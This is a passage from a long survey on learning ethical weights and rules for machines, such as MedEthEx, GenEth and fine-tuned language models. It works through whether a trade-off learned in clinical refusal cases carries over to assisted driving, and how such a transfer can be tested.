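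Alcaraz and colleagues tried four formulas for applying modifiers. All four give the same result for the cake, but they can give different results for the tired driver. With weights of 1, 1 and 3 for harm, benefit and autonomy, the refusal contributes 9 and the risk of harm 4, so the car accepts the refusal. Suppose heavy traffic amplifies the risk with a strength of 2. If the formula adds the strength to the risk, the risk rises to 6 and the car still accepts. If it multiplies the risk by 1 plus the strength, the risk rises to 12 and the car asks again.

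Drowsiness could similarly reduce the weight of the driver's refusal. The Andersons instead handle reduced capacity by giving the refusal a lower autonomy tag. Either approach is reasonable, but using both would count the drowsiness twice.

### Where the accuracy comes from

Alcaraz and colleagues tested their approach on artificial cases. A computer generated a random graph of reasons and modifiers, with weights between 0 and 5. It then created 500 cases, each with five options and some of the considerations in the graph, and calculated which options were permissible. The researchers gave a genetic algorithm the graph's structure but not its weights. The algorithm estimated the weights from 200 cases and used the estimates to predict the answers in the other 300.

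The predictions were about 90% accurate with 50 considerations and still above 80% with 100. Accuracy remained between 92% and 96% when the algorithm learned with a different formula from the one that generated the cases, but the algorithm could compensate by choosing different weights. A team that reuses finished weights can't do this, so it should also use the formula they were learned with.

Even a 40% chance of a random answer in training did little harm, but real mistakes are likely to do more. Random errors among five options are scattered and don't support any particular set of weights, but when a case has only two options, every wrong verdict supports the same wrong answer. Random errors also tend to cancel out, unlike the lopsided set of cases that caused METHAD's problem with refusals.

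Equal weights, with no learning, gave the right answer in 62% to 73% of cases, while picking one of the five options at random would be right at most about 20% of the time. Most of the accuracy must therefore come from the structure, meaning which considerations are present, which option each one bears on, and whether it is a reason or a modifier.

Alcaraz and colleagues say that good weights add 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy, but that is roughly the gap between the equal-weight results and a perfect score. The weights their algorithm learned added 22 to 28 points.

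In these tests, the graph's structure was correct by construction. For real cases, experts would have to supply it, and they may well disagree, as VALUEPRISM's physicians often did on much simpler tags. A team that reuses a graph built for clinical cases should worry at least as much about its arrows as about its weights. If the graph has no arrow from other road users to the option of asking again, no choice of weights can correct the omission.

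Judges can supply part of the structure along with their verdicts. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a moral judge corrects a learning agent by naming the obligation the agent violated and the fact that gave rise to it. The agent's reasoning then agrees with that correction in every later situation with the same morally relevant facts. The judge has to provide more than a verdict, but the program no longer has to infer which fact mattered.

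### Weights that depend on facts or alternatives

Another approach gives the principles no weights and puts numbers on the facts of the case instead. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, describe a care robot that offers medicine to a severely ill patient with reduced mental capacity, who refuses it. They score the refusal at 9 out of 10 and the risk of physical harm at 7, so the program's result slightly favours withholding the medicine, though a person can overrule it.

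They set these numbers by hand. The example shows why modifiers are useful. The patient's reduced capacity is counted in the assessment of risk but does not lower the 9, which measures only how reluctant the patient is. An attenuator on the refusal could have reversed the recommendation.

A reason may also need more than one weight. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises Tucker's theory, which gives each reason two weights. The justifying weight helps make an option permissible, and the requiring weight helps make the alternative impermissible.

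In Tucker's example, you can save a child from a burning building and be severely burned, stand by and watch, or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight, while saving the child has 100 of each. You may stand by, because the justifying weight of avoiding the burns is greater than the requiring weight of saving the child. You may also save the child, because nothing requires you to avoid the burns. If each reason had only one weight, 500 for avoiding the burns and 100 for saving the child, the rescue would be wrong.

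The alternatives matter too. You avoid the burns whether you stand by or go to the café, so only the promise matters to that choice, and you may not just stand by. Yu and colleagues don't estimate any weights from cases, but the example suggests that weights fitted to choices between two options may fail when there is a third, as when a car can slow down as well as accept the refusal or ask again.

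### Context in real judgments

METHAD's cases came from casebooks, and the graphs of reasons have been tested only on artificial problems. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, looked for context effects in people's actual choices. They fitted a separate model to the answers of each of 55 participants in the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues.

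Their model first converts each feature of a patient into points, then compares the two patients' totals. The conversion can include a threshold, and one feature can change how the model converts the others. With plain weights, neither is possible, and anyone who knows the separate effects of two changes to a patient can work out their combined effect.

For one participant, the extra years of life from a transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependents. A first dependent also counted for much more than a second. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices in new pairs, compared with 76% for plain weights and 70% for a decision tree (a set of branching yes-or-no questions). The difference between the model and plain weights is smaller than the variation between test runs.

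Averaged over all participants, the context model and plain weights were both 90% accurate in one study. In the other, the context model was 90% accurate and plain weights were 89% accurate. There wasn't much room for improvement, since people sometimes changed their answers to the controversial pairs.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) found an equally small gain in driving dilemmas. It used 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public choose which of two groups a driverless car should kill. A plain model with a weight for each type of person or animal, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, predicted 75.6% of the decisions. A neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers predicted 76.8%, but it did worse than the plain model on small samples.

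Agrawal and colleagues then used the network to find what the plain model was missing. They looked at the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, rather than those where the plain model was furthest from the raw answers, because the largest gaps from the raw answers were often noise. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11 to 26% made that choice. After the researchers added the combinations they had found, the plain model also reached 76.8%, and each of its weights had a readable label.

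One of these combinations is an attenuator. Participants were less willing to save pedestrians who were crossing illegally, but this penalty was smaller for groups made up only of children than for children with an adult. In a follow-up experiment, three of the four differences this pattern predicted were statistically significant. Studies like this measure how the public judges, which may not be how a car ought to behave, but they are a good way to find a modifier nobody had thought to include.

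### Why a small gain can matter for transfer

Context is worth modelling for anyone who plans to reuse the weights, even if these results make it seem hardly worthwhile. Average accuracy in the source application depends on which circumstances are common there.

Suppose a refusal always has an autonomy difference of 3, and the right autonomy weight is 3 for a clear-headed person and 1 for a drowsy or confused one. If nine out of ten patients in the clinic are clear-headed, a single fitted weight will probably be close to 3 and give the right answer for most of them, so adding a modifier for confusion would barely improve accuracy.

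But a car that recommends a stop only when it detects tiredness is built to handle drowsy drivers, and the borrowed autonomy weight of 3 would fail most often with them. Suppose the harm weight is 1 and the differences are −4 for harm, +3 for autonomy and 0 for benefit. The borrowed weight gives −4 + 9 = +5, so the car accepts the refusal. The right autonomy weight for a drowsy driver, 1, gives −4 + 3 = −1, so the car should ask again.

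This argument is based on arithmetic because none of these studies reused its weights, rules or trained model in a second application. They provide evidence only about methods. METHAD and the graphs of reasons both used genetic algorithms, and the kidney and driving studies both added context to plain weights, but each study started again with its own cases.

### Choosing a form

With a few dozen cases, it is usually best to start with plain weights. Four principles need four weights. If each of five yes-or-no circumstances can change each weight independently, there are 24 numbers to estimate, and if every combination of circumstances has its own set of weights, there are 128. In Boerstler and colleagues' simulations, even 60 error-free answers weren't enough to determine plain weights precisely, so 50 dilemmas like VALUEPRISM's could support one or two modifiers at most.

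Rules are a better choice if the cases are few but clear, and if some principle should hold no matter how much is at stake on the other side. They also suit a builder who must be able to trace a decision to particular cases. They are a poor choice if the judges often contradict themselves.

A network like METHAD's needs more cases than METHAD had. Meier and colleagues think refining its recommendations would take hundreds more, and Meier says clinical use would require much higher agreement than 75%. Ethicists can check whether each connection between the network's labelled nodes has a sensible sign and strength, but following one recommendation through 54 connections and several rounds of updating is much harder than reading a sum of three terms. An unrestricted neural network makes sense only with a very large data set, and even then it may be most useful for finding what a simpler model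 lacks.

A model can predict choices well without explaining them. Plain weights predicted the kidney participant's choices almost as well as the context model, but they did not show that extra years counted only for patients without dependents. If an auditor needs to know why a system favours one option, it is worth asking the experts whether the proposed modifier matches their reasons, then testing it on pairs of cases that differ only in that circumstance.

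Teams can therefore add modifiers one at a time, starting with the cases that plain weights get wrong, and keep the modifiers that improve predictions on new cases. They should also keep modifiers for circumstances that are rare in the source application but common in the target. For example, a clinic that expects a car company to use its results should include more confused and exhausted patients, even if a modifier for them hardly improves the clinic's own predictions.

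## Testing a learned rule set in a second application

A car company that receives weights or rules from a clinic can test them by counting their mistakes on driving cases that experts have already judged. Published tests of this kind are very rare, but the Andersons' six driving cases are enough to show how one works.

### How to run the test

The test has five steps:

1. List every principle that matters in the target application, and write down which source principle, if any, corresponds to it.
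2. Have annotators from both applications tag a few of the same situations, such as one in which somebody will probably die. If their numbers differ, rescale one set of tags to match the other.
3. Freeze the learned trade-off, including the formula that combines the principles, before anyone looks at the target verdicts.
4. Use the frozen weights or rules to predict the verdict in each target case.
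5. Count the correct predictions, and compare the count with what equal weights achieve and with what a refit on target cases achieves.

How the borrowed weights compare with equal weights and with weights refitted to the target application matters more than how many cases they get right. Equal weights already gave the right answer in 62 to 73% of the artificial cases that Alcaraz and colleagues generated, so borrowed weights that score 70% may be no better than equal ones. If refitted weights do much better than the borrowed ones, the target application probably needs a different trade-off. The refitted weights have to be tested on cases they weren't fitted to, or they will look better than they are. With only ten or so target cases, they can also do worse than the borrowed weights simply because there are too few cases to fit them well.

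The test needs a fair number of cases. If weights from the first application get 75% of 50 cases right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so the test could easily fail to distinguish a useful trade-off from a useless one.

### The clinic weights on the road

The invented clinic's weights were 1 for benefit, 1.5 for harm avoidance and 2 for autonomy. Two of the five driving principles, the driver's autonomy and the prevention of imminent harm to people, have obvious counterparts in the clinic. Staying in lane, keeping to the speed limit and preventing damage to vehicles have none, so they get no weight. The clinic's benefit weight goes unused because it matches no driving principle.

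The table applies these weights to the tags that Anderson and Anderson gave the six cases. A positive score means the weights favour the action the ethicist judged right. The last column uses a weight of 1 for all five driving principles.

| Situation | Autonomy | Harm prevention | Score with clinic weights | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane | 2 × 2 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
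| 2. Driver weaves | 2 × −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to hospital | 2 × 2 | 1.5 × 2 | +7 | +2 |
| 4. Hay bale, vehicle close behind | 2 × −2 | 1.5 × 4 | +2 | +3 |
| 5. Driver speeds for no reason | 2 × −2 | 0 | −4 | +2 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person | 2 × −2 | 1.5 × 2 | −1 | 0 |

On these six cases, the clinic weights do worse than equal weights. The clinic weights get cases 1, 3 and 4 right and the other three wrong, while equal weights get four right and tie on the other two. A car that always took control would also get four right.

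Case 6 is the alarming one, because the car would let the driver hit a pedestrian. In the log-odds model, a score of −1 means that 27% of the clinicians would take control. That figure is implausible for real clinicians, and the clinic's data don't support it, since the clinicians were never asked about pedestrians.

### What went wrong in each case

The failures in cases 2 and 5 come from missing principles. The ethicist wanted the car to take control because the driver was weaving or speeding, but the clinic's rule set has no weight for either. Of the two principles that carry over, harm and autonomy, only autonomy differs between the options, and it favours leaving the driver alone, so no positive weights for the two could get these cases right.

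Refitting the weights can hide this problem. If the car's builders refit using only harm and autonomy, a harm weight of 2 and an autonomy weight of −1 get five of the six cases right, missing only case 1. The score is much better, but the negative weight means that respecting the driver's wishes counts against an action. It compensates for the missing principles, because in most of these cases a driver who is left alone does something dangerous or illegal. A weight with an implausible sign is a good reason to look for a principle that nobody tagged.

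Case 6 could instead be a problem with the tags. Anderson and Anderson scored hitting the pedestrian at −1 for harm, but scored the crash behind the hay bale at −2. An annotator trained in the clinic, where likely severe harm scores −2, would surely score hitting the pedestrian at −2 as well. If preventing the collision then scored +2, the harm difference would be 4, the total would be −4 + 6 = +2, and the car would take control.

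The weights could also be at fault. If we keep the published tags and raise the harm weight to any value above 2, the car also takes control, and cases 1, 3 and 4 still come out right. Telling a wrong weight from a wrong tag takes a second case. Suppose the car is moving slowly and the pedestrian would only be bruised, so that the harm difference is 2 on the clinic's scale. The borrowed weights would still let the driver carry on. If ethicists say that the car should brake, the fault is in the weights, because the harm tag is already correct.

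The remaining possibility is that the target application combines the principles differently. Evidence for this would be a set of target verdicts that no weights fit even when every principle is present and correctly tagged, as happened with MedEthEx's four refusals. The driving cases don't show this, since the five weights given earlier fit all six. But six cases are weak evidence, and a larger set might well contain a verdict that no weights can match.

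How an error is classified also depends on how the principles were matched. One could argue that lane-keeping and speed limits only matter because ignoring them hurts people, and count all four safety principles as harm avoidance. The clinic weights then give the right answer in four cases instead of three, and raising the harm weight above 2 gives the right answer in all six, so the only error under this matching is the harm weight, and no principle is missing.

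Both matchings are reasonable, so the builders should choose one before they see the verdicts. Otherwise they can try several and report the one that makes the weights look best. They could also ask the ethicists about a driver who weaves on a closed, empty track. If the ethicists would leave that driver alone, lane-keeping was probably just a sign of danger.

### Who is harmed

The best explanation of case 6 is that harm means something different in the two applications. In the clinic, harm falls on the person who makes the choice. Anderson and colleagues say that the worker must respect a fully autonomous refusal because patients should control what happens to their own bodies. The tags don't include this reason, which the clinic's annotators had no need to record because it applied to every case they saw.

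In the driving application, the harm falls on a pedestrian who had no part in the choice. The driver's authority over their own body doesn't extend to the pedestrian's, so the rule set still gives autonomy a weight of 2 even though the reason for the larger weight no longer applies.

The builders can check this with two cases that have the same tags. In one, the driver is heading for a pedestrian. In the other, the driver is alone and heading for a ditch, with the same risk of injury. If ethicists want the car to take control in the first case but not the second, harm to the driver and harm to other people need separate weights. The clinic's weight of 1.5 then applies only to the ditch case, and the clinic has no weight for the pedestrian case.

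A clinic's cases could provide a weight for harm to others, because some patients put other people at risk, such as a patient with infectious tuberculosis who refuses to stay in isolation. If the clinic included a few cases like this and tagged harm to others separately, its weights would be much more useful to a car company.

### The medical rules on the road

MedEthEx's clauses get four of the six driving cases right, which is better than the clinic weights. They fail on weaving and speeding for the same reason as the weights. But the car stops for the pedestrian, because one clause prefers any option that scores at least 1 point better on harm and no more than 2 points worse on autonomy.

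This success depends on how the driver's autonomy is scored. Anderson and Anderson gave leaving the driver in control +1 for autonomy, which is MedEthEx's score for a choice that isn't fully autonomous. That seems right for a driver who hasn't noticed the pedestrian, since they aren't really choosing to hit them. But if the driver has seen the pedestrian and means to hit them, the choice is informed and free of pressure, so it would score +2, and the autonomy difference would rise from 2 to 3. MedEthEx's first clause, which lets a religious patient refuse a life-saving drug, would then leave the driver in control, even if the driver would kill the pedestrian.

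Applying GenEth's driving rule to the four medical refusals causes the same kinds of problems. The rule gets two of them right. It fails on the facial surgery because it has no clause about benefit, so it never recommends trying again solely because a treatment would transform the patient's life. It also fails on the antibiotic, where it would have the worker keep pressing the religious patient, because it puts preventing harm ahead of respecting autonomy.

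The tests are tiny, and the same research group wrote all ten cases. Still, in both directions the rule gives the wrong answer in the case where a person's choice conflicts with a severe harm, the conflict people most want such a rule to settle.

### GenEth's test with ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's learned rules in four applications, but did not apply a rule learned for one application to another. They called their method an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by comparing its answers with a person's. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Anderson and Anderson compared the ethicists' answers with those given by the rules.

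The ethicists agreed with the rules in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five, the project's own ethicist, agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%, with individual rates from 75% to 89%. At least one ethicist disagreed on 11 of the 28 questions, but a majority agreed on every question. Anderson and Anderson think that clearer wording would increase agreement.

About 60% of the questions came from the cases that GenEth had learned from. In driving, for example, the ethicists saw all six training cases and only two new ones, about a driver slightly over the speed limit and a hay bale with no vehicle behind. GenEth's rules fit their training cases by design, so an outside ethicist who disagrees about one of these cases is disagreeing with the verdict that somebody gave GenEth. Only the new questions, about 11 across four applications, test how well the program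 generalises.

The result is decent evidence that the method can be reused. An ethicist and a program worked through cases in four quite different applications, and each time they arrived at a rule that most other ethicists accepted. But each application had its own rule, so the result is no evidence that a rule learned in one application can be reused in another. The four rules and 28 questions already existed, so trying each rule on the other applications' questions would have taken very little work, and it would have been the first proper test of this kind of transfer.

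The ethicists disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment. Anderson and Anderson find this reassuring, since they don't expect machines to handle such sensitive decisions alone. But it raises a concern about using medicine as the source application, because the Andersons chose it partly for the agreement among its ethicists.

### From MedEthEx to a robot

The Andersons came closest to reusing a rule set with EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medication. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a first version, which they programmed into Nao, a humanoid robot. Nao brings the patient a drug, reminds them to take it and emails an overseer, usually a doctor, when a refusal becomes serious enough.

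In their first paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson explain that Nao's rule came from the 2006 work on treatment refusals and was later used to guide the robot. Emailing the overseer replaced trying again to persuade the patient. *Robot Be Good* can give the impression that the rule was learned from cases about reminders, because it introduces the reminder scenario as the first test of the Andersons' method and then reports the rule that their program learned from "particular cases".

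The three principles and most of the rule carried over, but one condition did not. In the clinic, the worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous. In *Robot Be Good*, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This version of the rule doesn't mention how autonomous the refusal is.

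The likely reason, given in the GenEth paper, is that reminders don't need such a wide scale for autonomy. On the narrower scale, the autonomy difference is always 2, so MedEthEx's first clause, which requires 3, can never apply. That clause protected the religious patient. Without it, the Nao robot would report him if he refused his antibiotic.

This has some merit, because a robot can't judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and the overseer it emails can. But the Andersons assume that the robot's patients are competent adults, many of whose refusals must be fully autonomous, and the robot lacks the part of the medical rule written for such people.

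#### The cut-offs in hours

The robot also needed a new way to produce tags, because the harm from a missed dose grows with time. The overseer enters the greatest harm a missed dose could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the greatest benefit of the drug, and how long that benefit would take to be lost. The robot uses these values to keep updating how far each option satisfies or violates the three principles.

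Suppose a missed dose would cause severe harm after eight hours, and the tags change at a steady rate. Over that time, the harm tag goes from 0 to −2 for not notifying the overseer and from 0 to +2 for notifying. The difference grows by one point every two hours. MedEthEx's clause on harm requires a difference of at least 1, so the robot notifies the overseer after two hours. The clause on benefit requires at least 3, so if only a large benefit were at stake, the robot would wait six hours. If only a small benefit were at stake, the difference would never exceed 2, and the robot would never notify the overseer.

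These times depend on minimum differences in harm that the clinic's cases never tested. The two options in those cases were always 0, 2 or 4 points apart on harm, so a minimum of 1 gives the same answer as a minimum of 2 in all 18 possible cases. MedEthEx used 1 only because it is the looser of the two. Unless the robot rounds its tags to whole numbers, the choice between these minimums determines whether it emails the doctor after two hours or after four. Anyone who borrows a rule should look for such gaps in the source cases, since a cut-off anywhere in the gap would have fitted those cases just as well.

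#### What a refit found

The Andersons did not publish a count of how often the robot's decisions matched ethicists' verdicts, but they did something close to a refit. When they built GenEth, they gave it three cases about reminders and no part of the old rule. It learned a rule that they describe as equivalent to the medical one for this dilemma. The new rule's three clauses match the second, third and fourth clauses of MedEthEx's rule.

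This is the best evidence in the Andersons' work that a learned rule can hold in a second application, but it isn't strong, because the Andersons set out to rediscover the old rule and chose their cases accordingly. The two applications are also very similar, since both involve a patient who refuses treatment and use the same three principles.

Even so, the rule failed for the next patient, who doesn't answer the reminder at all. The robot would have left this patient alone because the rule lacked the principle of interaction, which the ethicist then added. MedEthEx's patients had all given an answer, so the problem had never come up. One new case exposed it, which suggests that a transfer test should begin with situations that are common in the target application but impossible in the source.

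In *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons write that a robot with more to do, such as fetching drinks or finding a nurse, would need a more complicated principle than the medical rule. They later used GenEth to develop one for the Nao robot, with seven duties instead of three.

### Classifiers that detect moral values

Researchers have tested transfer between applications much more thoroughly for a simpler task, detecting the moral values that a text expresses. Most programs for this task look for the values in moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that groups moral concerns into pairs such as care and harm, or fairness and cheating. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) distinguishes within-domain tests, which use training and test texts from the same source, from cross-domain tests, which use texts from different sources.

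Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) published the first extensive cross-domain study, *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*. They trained BERT, an early language model, to label values in texts from seven domains and compared four ways of transferring it to a new domain. The classifier could carry over some of what it had learned. Training it first on other domains gave good results even when few labelled texts from the new domain were available, and reduced confusion among values that were rare in the new domain.

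The classifier also suffered from catastrophic forgetting, meaning that it got worse at the old domains after further training on the new one, even when that training used only a small part of the data. Refitting weights can cause the same problem. Suppose the car company raises the harm weight to 3 so that the car stops for pedestrians, and the clinic then adopts the updated weights. When one step of harm avoidance conflicts with one step of autonomy, the updated weights predict that 73% of the clinicians would try again to persuade the patient, but only 38% would. A team that refits should keep the old weights for the old application, or at least test the new ones there.

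Liscio and colleagues found that at least one annotator agreed with the classifier in most of its errors. Some apparent failures of transfer are therefore cases on which people disagree. A transfer test for weights should also keep each expert's verdict, because a prediction that two of five experts agree with is a much smaller mistake than one that none of them agree with.

*Learning to Adapt Domain Shifts of Moral Values via Instance Weighting* (2022) examines why performance drops. It reports a strong correlation between a classifier's performance and shifts in morality and language across Twitter posts about seven social movements. Giving some training examples more weight than others improved classification by up to 12.1%. On a new set of posts about COVID-19 vaccines, the gain was at most 5.26%.

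Newer language models have made much of this training unnecessary. For *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) assembled 16 labelled datasets based on four theories of values. They found that a prompted language model, with no further training, beat classifiers trained for the task across several domains and theories. They recommend asking the model to score all the related values at once.

None of these programs weighs principles against each other. A classifier might label a passage about the tired driver as involving harm, but it wouldn't determine whether the harm should outweigh the driver's refusal. Many classifiers don't even indicate whether an action respects a value or violates it. MoralBERT, one of the models that *Less Is Moral* (2026) compares, does indicate this. Its output is therefore closer to a tag, which needs a direction as well as a principle.

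A good classifier could still help with the early steps of a transfer test. It could draft tags for thousands of accident reports or drivers' complaints, which people would then correct, or count how often two values appear together. It would help less with finding missing principles, because it detects only the values on its list. The five standard moral foundations don't include autonomy, so a team that relied on them would leave out one side of the clinic's trade-off from the start.

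## Language models trained on annotated dilemmas

A language model can learn from annotated cases without anyone first choosing a formula or a rule set. Developers train it on dilemmas with the right option marked until it picks those options, then test it on new dilemmas. A car company that adopted a clinic's model would rely on the model's trained behaviour, because it would have no explicit rules or weights for each principle to copy. Nearly all the evidence here concerns that behaviour.

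### How a priority gets into a model

A language model uses billions of internal numbers to calculate how likely each possible next word is. Engineers also call these numbers weights, but "parameters" is clearer here because no single number stands for an ethical principle.

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples. Suppose a developer shows the model the antibiotic refusal and asks for A (accept) or B (try again). The model gives each a probability of 50%, and the label is A. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each trainable parameter would make A more likely, then makes all the changes at once. After thousands of dilemmas, the model may become more likely to choose options that respect autonomy, even in cases it has never seen. The priority given to autonomy is then spread over parameters that also handle grammar and medical facts.

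Other methods reward the model for answers that people prefer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for where such training ends up if nothing limits the model. For two options, it comes to this:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + β × (reward difference)

β controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. Suppose 55 of 100 clinicians would accept a particular refusal. Under the log-odds model, the reward difference is about 0.2. If the model started at 50% and β is 10, its log-odds rise to 2, and it accepts the refusal 88% of the time. If β is 20, it accepts 98% of the time. Because training can turn a nearly even split among clinicians into a strong preference in the model, the model's percentages are a poor guide to how heavily the clinicians weigh autonomy.

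Researchers can still estimate weights from a trained model's choices, as Chandak and colleagues did, but those weights summarise its answers and don't correspond to a part of the model that anyone could adjust. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) looked for something that could be adjusted. They searched Llama models for directions, meaning patterns of internal activity, that correspond to four values in questions about climate policy. The directions that best detected a value were almost unrelated to the ones that made the model emphasise it. The directions that changed emphasis also overlapped heavily with each other, so pushing the model one unit towards one value typically pushed it 0.7 to 0.85 units towards another.

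Pan and colleagues corrected for the overlap mathematically. A judge then found more emphasis on the intended value in 56.8% of comparisons with the unmodified model, and more emphasis on the other values in 42.9%, where 50% would mean no change. The correction helped, but it gave only weak control over which values the model emphasized.

### Teaching a model one priority

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) trained small models to put one principle ahead of another. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 12,000 two-option dilemmas, 4,000 for each pairing of honesty, justice and autonomy. The dilemmas covered 20 areas of life, including healthcare, family and the workplace. Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked the labels and wording and proposed edits to about a third of the dilemmas.

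In their published example, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. The teenager worries about being fair to the sibling, yet the dilemma is labeled as a conflict between honesty and autonomy. The physicians in VALUEPRISM also found it hard to agree on tags, and here a model assigned them.

Agarwal and Choudhury labelled these dilemmas by a fixed rule, without expert verdicts. They picked a priority, such as honesty over justice, and always counted the honest option as right. The models therefore had to learn a strict ranking, in which honesty wins however grave the injustice. No finite weights would fit such labels best, which is the same problem that unanimous clinicians cause for the log-odds model. A model can score well just by identifying the honest option.

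The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Before training on the dilemmas, they mostly chose whichever option came first. After training on 3,200 dilemmas per pair, they chose the intended option more than 98% of the time on dilemmas held back from training, in all five languages tested. They scored above 90% on 60 dilemmas written by people.

The human-written set makes it less likely that the models had merely learned GPT-4o's phrasing. But it has only 20 dilemmas per pair, and a model that gets 18 of 20 right could have a true accuracy from about 70% to 97%. The set also tests new wording more than new applications, since the training dilemmas covered many areas of life. Leaving healthcare out of the training set and testing on it alone would have been an easy transfer test with the same data.

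Telling a model which principle to prefer takes fewer resources than training it, and sometimes works as well. When Agarwal and Choudhury told OpenAI's GPT-5 mini in English to put justice ahead of autonomy, it did so 99% of the time. When they told it in Hindi to put honesty ahead of justice, it did so 62% of the time, slightly less often than with no instruction.

### Reversing a priority and chaining two together

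Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to reverse a learned priority by arithmetic on the model's parameters. They subtracted the original model's parameters from the trained model's to get the changes training made, called a task vector, and then subtracted this vector from the original model. The resulting model produced garbage instead of the opposite priority, because training had also taught the model to answer in the required format, and the subtraction reversed that too.

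A toy example with two parameters shows how they got round this. Suppose training a model to put honesty over justice changes a format parameter by +3 and a priority parameter by +2. Training two more models towards opposite priorities produces changes of (+3, +1) and (+3, −1). The average of these two changes is (+3, 0), which is the format change alone. Subtracting it from the first model's change leaves the priority change, (0, +2). The developer can then add the format change and subtract the priority change, for a total of (+3, −2).

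Real task vectors contain millions of numbers, and Agarwal and Choudhury had to use labelled dilemmas to search for the best amounts to add and subtract. With the priority reversed this way, the larger model reached at least 97% of the accuracy of direct training, except for honesty and justice in Hindi, where it reached 85%. The smaller model reached at least 80%. So a learned priority can be partly separated from the rest of the model, even though nobody can identify it by reading the numbers.

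With fitted weights, a model that put honesty above justice and justice above autonomy would also put honesty above autonomy. Agarwal and Choudhury combined the change for honesty over justice with the change for justice over autonomy, and tested the combination on dilemmas between honesty and autonomy. It did little better than guessing, however they adjusted the amount of each change.

The angle between the two changes may help explain why. If each principle had its own direction in the parameters, with equal lengths and at right angles to the others, the two changes would be "honesty minus justice" and "justice minus autonomy". Justice appears with opposite signs, so the angle between the changes would be 120 degrees, and adding them would cancel justice and leave "honesty minus autonomy". Agarwal and Choudhury instead found that the changes were nearly perpendicular, as if they had no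 principle in common.

The angle is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated lists of millions of numbers are nearly always close to perpendicular. But it is consistent with the failed combination. Each model seems to have learned how to weigh one pair of principles, without learning a separate weight for each principle that would carry over to a third pair. A car company could not assume that a model trained to weigh autonomy against benefit, and benefit against harm, would weigh autonomy against harm sensibly.

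### The principle, or something that goes with it

A model can choose the right option for the wrong reason. In all four of MedEthEx's cases, respecting the patient's autonomy means not intervening, and overriding it means intervening. A model trained only on such cases might learn to favour either autonomy or inaction, and testing it on the clinic's own cases could not show which.

A test in a self-driving car could distinguish a model that had learned to respect autonomy from one that had learned to favour inaction. Suppose a passenger on a clear road, in no danger, asks to stop at the next services. Respecting that wish requires an action, so the first model would stop and the second would drive on.

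*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built on this idea. It uses eleven values, six of them taken from Ross's duties, and pairs each with a superficial feature such as formal or informal language. A model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always prefers, say, a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The test then swaps the language styles, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

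Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta followed the underlying value only 30% of the time on average, and all nine scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the superficial features in their reasoning. Explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%.

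The examples covered eight application areas. Models followed the preferred value most often in commerce, healthcare and finance, and least often in communication, education and customer service, though the differences between areas were small. The type of value mattered more than the area. When the preferred value was tradition, models followed it 51% of the time. Each test question came from the same area as its examples, so the benchmark doesn't measure transfer from one area to another.

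These results concern learning from examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning on thousands of dilemmas might give different results, a question Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open. The nine models are also old by now, and the newest from OpenAI is GPT-4.1.

It also isn't clear that 30% is a failure. The examples fit both explanations perfectly, just as the antibiotic case fitted more than one set of weights. A user who always picks the formal assistant may really care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could tell which option embodied which value, and that people expected a user's values to guide such choices. But the researchers told these people what the user valued, so the check doesn't establish what a person would infer from the examples alone. The benchmark does show how these models tend to resolve ambiguity, and anyone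 who trains on a narrow set of cases should expect some ambiguity to remain.

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between areas in *HugAgent*. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, then asked models to predict how particular considerations affected each person's support for a policy. GPT-4o was right 75% of the time when it had read the person's views on the same topic, and 59% when it had read their views on a different one. Some of that drop probably reflects real differences in people's priorities, since they may weigh privacy differently in a hospital and on a street. The gap is still a reason for caution about applying priorities inferred in one area to another.

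### Training that carries over to new topics

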